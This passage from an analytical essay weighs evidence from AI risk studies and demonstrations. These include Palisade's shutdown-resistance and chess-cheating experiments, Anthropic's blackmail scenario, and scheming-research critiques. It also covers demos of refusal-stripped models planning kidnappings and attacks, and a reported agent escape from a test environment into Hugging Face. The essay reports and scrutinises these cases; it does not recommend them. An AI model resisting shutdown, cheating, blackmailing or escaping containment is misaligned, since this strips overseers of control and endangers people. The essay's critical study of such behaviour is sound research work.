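This explanation is only partly reassuring, because a model doesn't need a survival instinct to be hard to switch off. A commenter on the Google DeepMind write-up argued that the results fit an old worry about AI, that a capable system has a reason to avoid being switched off because it would get in the way of almost any goal. The commenter added that developers can't write an instruction against every such shortcut. One of the researchers replied that avoiding shutdown to finish the task at hand is much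 narrower than a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of the general tendency.

Thorstad thinks the study does little to support the more ambitious argument that future systems would resist shutdown even while causing an existential catastrophe. The evidence comes from one task in one study, and the task involved no serious harm. Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in the models Google DeepMind tested. Thorstad also says that the problem lies largely with Grok 4, one of 13 models, but this is overstated. Palisade's 23.4% for o4-mini came from runs in which the system prompt told the model to allow shutdown, and BlueDot's participant found the same problem. Still, resisting shutdown during an arithmetic task is very different from resisting it while causing a catastrophe, so the more ambitious argument needs other evidence.

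### How hard did Palisade look?

All of these results could be accurate and still give a misleading picture if they were chosen because they support a conclusion and the rest were left out. In a dispute on LessWrong, a commenter broadly sympathetic to Palisade worried that its studies could become part of a campaign that filters evidence in this way. The commenter conceded that if the chess study had found nothing, Palisade and its allies would not have concluded that there was no problem.

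Another commenter, Zack M. Davis, was harsher. Davis argued that an organisation has a problem when it looks for results that will persuade people of its message, whether the message is that AI is dangerous or that cigarettes are safe. He said nobody could blame readers for waiting for an outside replication.

Ladish also used cigarettes in his answer, saying that researchers who already suspect that smoking causes cancer can do good work as long as they report negative results and don't overstate positive ones. But he accepted that how hard someone searched for an example matters. He expects that a determined researcher could get a model to do almost anything up to some level of complexity, so people are right to be sceptical of a striking example when they don't know how much work went into finding it.

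An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose models misbehave either in 2% of the setups that a researcher might build or in 20% of them, and we want to know which. A researcher tries $n$ independent setups and tells us only that at least one of them worked. This report is more likely in the 20% world than in the 2% world by a factor of

$$\frac{1-(1-0.20)^n}{1-(1-0.02)^n}.$$

If the researcher tried one setup, the factor is 10. If they tried two, it is about 9, and someone who began by thinking the two worlds equally likely should now be about 90% confident in the 20% world. If they tried fifty, the factor is only about 1.6, because fifty attempts would probably produce an example in either world. The same person should then be about 61% confident.

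Reporting the failures can completely change the conclusion. If we learn that exactly one of the fifty setups worked, the evidence favours the 2% world by about 2,000 to 1.

Ladish says that shutdown resistance appeared in about the second thing Palisade tried. A version of the paper under review in late 2025 gives more detail. The researchers had expected models to resist shutdown, and had also considered testing for self-replication and resource acquisition. After some exploratory work on each, they found that shutdown resistance was very easy to produce, and they hardly changed the setup after the first working version. They published nearly all their experiments, including exploratory ones, and described what was missing. If we count the three behaviours as three attempts, the factor in the example is still about 8. This is only a rough comparison, because the researchers may have tried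 several setups for each behaviour, but the study still compares much better than Anthropic's blackmail experiment, whose designers repeatedly revised the scenario to get more misbehaviour.

Palisade also left out of the chess study preliminary tests in which o1-preview interfered more often, a choice that is hard to explain as an attempt to alarm people. It excluded them because the rate later fell, possibly after OpenAI tightened the model's safeguards. Volkov told TIME about the omission.

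The charge of filtering fits Palisade's summaries better than its papers. In its fundraising appeal, Palisade Research says that some models disabled shutdown scripts "even when explicitly instructed not to". This is true, but it doesn't tell donors that stronger wording nearly eliminated the behaviour. Davis criticised Palisade for ignoring the Google DeepMind result, then apologised after learning that the September preprint discusses it. The appeal omits that result, although Palisade does acknowledge there that behavioural research "mostly produces existence proofs". Many of the people Palisade hopes to reach will read only a summary, so the caveat would be most useful there.

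### The comparison with ape language research

Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses across research on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compare this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without realising it. After Terrace published these results, funders abandoned the field.

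In the paper, Summerfield and colleagues mainly criticise research on scheming for relying on anecdotes, using too few control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing models as if they had human intentions. For shutdown resistance, they suggest a comparison with a harmless conflict, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert and also informing it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts, its wavering between a maths task and a shutdown order may also be an ordinary response to contradictory instructions.

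They were writing in July 2025, and later work on shutdown answers some of this. Schlatter and colleagues ran far more trials and compared many wordings. Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a useful control by moving the shutdown to the end of the task.

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who defended the blackmail experiment, welcomed the criticism and agreed with much of it. He thinks controls matter less when a study only aims to show that a behavior is possible. They are critical when it aims to find out how likely a model is to misbehave in practice, because it is trivially easy to get a model to do something by instructing it to. Palisade compares rates between models and draws conclusions about the effects of training, so by Hubinger's standard its studies need good controls.

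Hubinger firmly rejected the complaint about language. He argued that without words for beliefs and intentions, the papers would be much harder for the public to understand and no more scientific. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor, whose performance as a gangster doesn't tell us how the actor behaves offstage. Hubinger replied that a model's usual role is the assistant people deal with every day, so that character's behaviour matters a great deal and it makes sense to describe what it wants and believes.

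This is a reasonable defence of such language in general, but "cheating" also implies that the character knew it was supposed to follow the rules, which the chess study left unclear. The word may also mislead the public. Ladish himself says that one of the most common mistakes people make about AIs is thinking they are more like people than they are, and a headline about a model cheating at chess is likely to encourage that mistake.

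## Do demonstrations change minds better than papers do?

A demonstration can get officials' attention, make them more concerned, give them more accurate beliefs or lead them to act. It can have one of these effects without the others. A legislator may enjoy a demo and then forget it, or come away frightened of the wrong thing. CivAI's theory of change depends on officials forming accurate beliefs and acting on them, but nearly all the evidence that demonstrators can cite is of attention or concern.

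### Reactions in Congress

In its fundraising appeal, Palisade Research says members of Congress have repeatedly cited its work. It quotes Representative Scott Perry, who told a House hearing that "the AI has chosen on occasion to further its goals" rather than the goals of the people who wrote its code. Perry was right that models had done things their developers did not want. But in both of Palisade's best-known studies, the model was pursuing a task the researchers had set, and someone who heard only Perry's summary could easily think it had plans of its own.

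Perry's case is also weak evidence that demos work better than papers, because Palisade published those findings as written research. Palisade also says that the policymakers it briefs get substantial value from its explanations of other people's work, such as the charts in METR's research reports that show the trend in the length of tasks AI can complete.

To make its explanations clearer, Palisade held about 65 sessions in 2025 in which it paid small groups, including college students and people recruited online, to hear its account of AI and interrupt when something seemed wrong or confusing. Staff revised the presentation and tried it on new groups. This probably made the presentation easier to follow, but it could also have made listeners more likely to agree without understanding more. Only a factual test afterwards would show whether they had understood it.

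The most dramatic reactions were to demos by the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha funded by the Department of Homeland Security. On 22 April 2026 it brought "abliterated" models, whose refusal mechanism has been disabled, to the House of Representatives. Nickel (2026), in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, reported that members typed in their own requests. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE also gave reporters research in which an ordinary model refused to plan an attack and an abliterated one complied. This comparison is useful because it shows what the safeguards were preventing.

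The committee invited NCITE back on 1 September to show the models to the rest of Congress. According to NCITE (2026), Representative Don Bacon had not known about abliterated models before then. This was important for him to learn because anyone can download such models for free and run them privately.

Another exchange that day was less informative. A congressional staffer got a model to plan a terrorist attack and then asked whether to carry it out. The model replied, "Yes, you should." The staffer called this a wake-up call, because the AI will tell you what to do "and then tell you to do it". But a model altered to stop refusing will probably go along with most suggestions, so its answer is very weak evidence that AI systems tend to encourage terrorism.

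Pedro Allende, the department's under secretary for science and technology, said that typing in a request and seeing the result was "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson", unlike a briefing or a piece of paper. His department pays for NCITE's work, but his comment is the plainest endorsement of CivAI's premise from a senior official.

### Did the demonstration cause anything?

Members of the committee said the April demo made regulating AI feel newly urgent, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). But the day after the demo, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff classified briefings on their new models' hacking abilities. Garbarino had also been holding private roundtables with AI executives.

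Some members had been worried for months. August Pfluger, who called the demo "very scary", had already written a bill on terrorists' use of generative AI, which the House passed in November 2025 (San Angelo Live, *Pfluger’s AI Terror Threat Bill Passes U.S. House Unanimously*, 2025). In June 2026 one of the committee's subcommittees held a hearing on AI security. Pillsbury's *Unpacking the House Homeland Security Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hearing* summarizes a discussion of how AI helps attackers and defenders find software flaws, a topic much closer to the companies' briefings than to kidnappings and bombs.

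Congress was also becoming more interested in AI anyway. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, an essay by the head of a think tank that lobbies on AI risk, counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by the summer of 2026. The number had been doubling about every five and a half months. At that rate, it grows by about 46% in three months, so even a demo with no effect would be followed by a large increase.

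Applause, like Lowenthal's and Moore's praise for CivAI, doesn't show that a demo changed minds, because nobody knows what the same people would have thought without it. NCITE could have tested the demo's effect by randomly choosing half of the interested offices to see it in April, showing it to the rest in September, and asking both groups the same questions in the summer.

### What people take from reading

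CivAI's theory of change also assumes that written evidence does not correct people's picture of AI. A small pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, seems to contradict this. Wilson had 100 people in the United States spend about three minutes reading one of four short texts about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned, and about 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation.

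These figures are weak evidence. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, and the other 80 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The study had no control group that read about something else. Wilson also asked people how the text had changed their concern, which encourages them to report a change, instead of measuring their concern before and after they read it.

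Wilson reports a "moderate impact" on concern, based on a Cohen's *f* of 0.228. Here that statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, so it can't show how much reading them changed anyone's concern. The differences between the texts were also not statistically significant (p = 0.179).

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) ran a much better test, questioning 815 people about AI before and after a reading session. Most read neutral explanations of how AI systems work, but 97 read excerpts from published articles warning of severe dangers. The warnings substantially changed readers' views, so text can change minds in a single sitting. The new views were not necessarily more accurate, since one excerpt said AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

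Hou and colleagues paid participants $16.50 and excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right. A congressional aide who receives a 50-page report gets no such payment or test. Demos may have an advantage mainly because they hold people's attention, not because they teach more than a report that someone has read.

Hou and colleagues mainly studied whether describing AI in human terms changes what people believe about it, and they found little or no immediate effect. This makes it somewhat less likely that Palisade's wording misled the public. But the phrases they tested, such as "how they think", are much milder than an accusation of cheating.

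### The closest test of first-hand experience

No published randomised trial appears to compare an AI demonstration with a paper containing the same facts. The closest study, *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), tested whether people respond more strongly to a risk when they write a story about facing it themselves. Participants described their circumstances to an AI system, which began a story about them and suggested sentences as they continued it. One control group read an expert-written story on the same issue, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

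The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding that delayed the participant's own medical appointment. The second, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The table shows how much more effective the personal story was than each alternative, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| How close the risk felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
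| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policy | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policy | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

An effect of 0.54 would move a typical person from the middle of the comparison group to about the 71st percentile, and an effect of 0.16 to only about the 56th. Personal stories made both risks feel closer by almost the same amount, but they changed policy views much more for one risk than for the other. A presenter therefore cannot assume that an audience that feels personally threatened has changed its views on policy.

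The personal story also increased support by 0.32 standard deviations more than the expert-written one among people who knew little about science funding, but the difference was close to zero among those who knew more. If demos work the same way, CivAI should expect to change fewer minds on a technology committee than among county clerks.

These results give CivAI more reason to expect that demos persuade people than that demos help people understand the risk. Imagining a satellite attack in detail doesn't tell anyone how likely an attack is, yet it made people more willing to pay to prevent one. A legislator who sees a fake scandal about themselves might react in the same way. The comparison with demos is also loose, because nobody in these experiments watched an AI system do anything dangerous, and the written alternative was a story rather than a research paper.

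### Memory and policy

In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2024), Thomas Graeber, Christopher Roth and Florian Zimmermann tested whether stories affect beliefs for longer than statistics do. Participants learned about products from either a statistic summarising many reviews or a story about one. Over the following day, the effect of the statistics on their beliefs faded by 73%, and the effect of the stories by 32%. If both effects had started out equal, the story's would have been about two and a half times as large a day later.

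A demo shows one vivid case, as a story does, so it may well stay in memory longer than a table of results, which shows how often a behavior occurs. Someone who has seen CivAI's blackmail demo and Anthropic's results might remember a week later that an AI blackmailed its boss, but forget how much the rate varied between models. However, the memory experiments were about consumer products and covered a single day, whereas a legislator may not vote on AI for months.

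*How Research Affects Policy* (2021), by Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and two colleagues, bears more directly on whether research influences officials. They ran experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw them. In another, telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. No controlled study of AI demos has measured their effect on policy action.

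This is strong evidence that research findings can move officials. It is weaker evidence that emailing them papers works, because the mayors heard about the letters in a short presentation. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a mayor can decide to send them alone. A state legislator who wants to regulate AI needs a majority and will face opposition from companies. The mayors also learned about one specific thing they could do. CivAI says it doesn't pitch policies to lawmakers, which may make its briefings more trustworthy but gives the audience less to act on.

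Congress recently received a message much like NCITE's in writing. In November 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, published a 61-page report on its covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, investigators got all four to produce plans for attacks in the United States. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) reported that Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, was preparing hearings. But Hassan had commissioned the report, so she was interested before she read it. The hearings are therefore no better evidence for papers than Garbarino's alarm is for demonstrations.

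### Distrust as a side effect

A deepfake demo might teach people to doubt real videos too. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022), John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow report two online experiments in which some participants were warned about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warnings made people more likely to believe that real videos were fake, without making them better at telling real videos from fake ones.

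A warning can lead people to catch more fakes without making them better at telling fake videos from real ones. Suppose someone watches ten fake videos and ten real ones. Before a warning, they call four of the fakes and one of the real videos fake, so they judge 13 of the 20 correctly. Afterwards, they call six of the fakes and three of the real videos fake. They catch 50% more fakes but still judge only 13 videos correctly. Outside an experiment, the change would do more harm, because most videos are real. If one video in a hundred were fake, the same person would wrongly reject about 100 more real videos for every extra fake they caught.

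A later study is consistent with this finding, although it is not a direct replication. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Emma Hoes and colleagues, 2024) tested common remedies such as fact-checking and media literacy advice in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The remedies made people less likely to believe false claims, but also less likely to believe true ones.

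CivAI's demos might work better than a written warning, because people who make a fake themselves may learn what the software does badly. But if the fake is nearly perfect, as Lowenthal thought his was, the demos might work worse, because viewers have no flaw to learn to spot and the easiest lesson to take away is general suspicion. CivAI could check by testing audiences on a mixture of real and fake recordings before and after a briefing, and counting how often they mistake either kind for the other.

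Talk of an AI catastrophe seems less likely to distract people from harms that are already happening, which is another side effect critics have warned about. Researchers showed different accounts of AI to more than 10,000 people in a study summarised in Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*. The catastrophic accounts raised concern about the future, but people remained more worried about present problems such as job losses and disinformation.

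### What alarmed Congress in September 2026?

Much of Congress was suddenly talking about AI a week after NCITE's second demo, but a former Anthropic employee's warning explains this much better than the demo does. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) traced the alarm to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit after four months and given up equity in the company. On 8 September Coxon wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several current employees publicly agreed, including Evan Hubinger, who had defended the blackmail study. Dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action.

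The legislative record also points to real events. In July an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Members of Congress cited that breach or Coxon's resignation when they explained what they were doing:

- In July, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran responded to the breach with a bill to let the government shut down rogue models, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026).
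- In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add rules on containing AI systems to a bill called the FRONTIER Act, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported.
- In September, Senator Josh Hawley planned an investigation of the breach, and three other senators negotiated a safety bill. People familiar with the talks said Coxon's resignation was the main motive, according to LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.
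- In November, 26 House members formed an AI safety caucus. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, quoted their announcement, which cited the breach and similar escapes by Anthropic's models.

The subject matter also fits this explanation. NCITE's demos showed people misusing models that had no safeguards, while most of these efforts were about companies losing control of their own systems. NCITE and the press named ten members as taking part in the demos. None of the ten was leading any of these efforts, although other members may have attended.

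Incidents also have an advantage over any demo because nobody staged them to persuade an audience. The research firm Engagious tested messages about AI risk on conservative and liberal focus groups that summer, and the story that worked with both included the Hugging Face breach (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). Coxon had no demo, only a short text, but it was hard to dismiss as marketing because Coxon had given up a stake in the company.

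Even so, the alarm did not immediately lead to action. Solender found no sign that House Republican leaders considered the matter urgent, and the House had only four more working days before the election. One senior Democrat thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

The demos may still have helped indirectly. A member who had watched a model plan a kidnapping in April might have taken the July breach more seriously than a colleague who had not. Politicians also tend to cite events their voters have heard of when explaining their decisions, so they may not mention a private briefing that influenced them. The House committee could look into this by comparing what April attendees did after the breach with what similar members who stayed away did.
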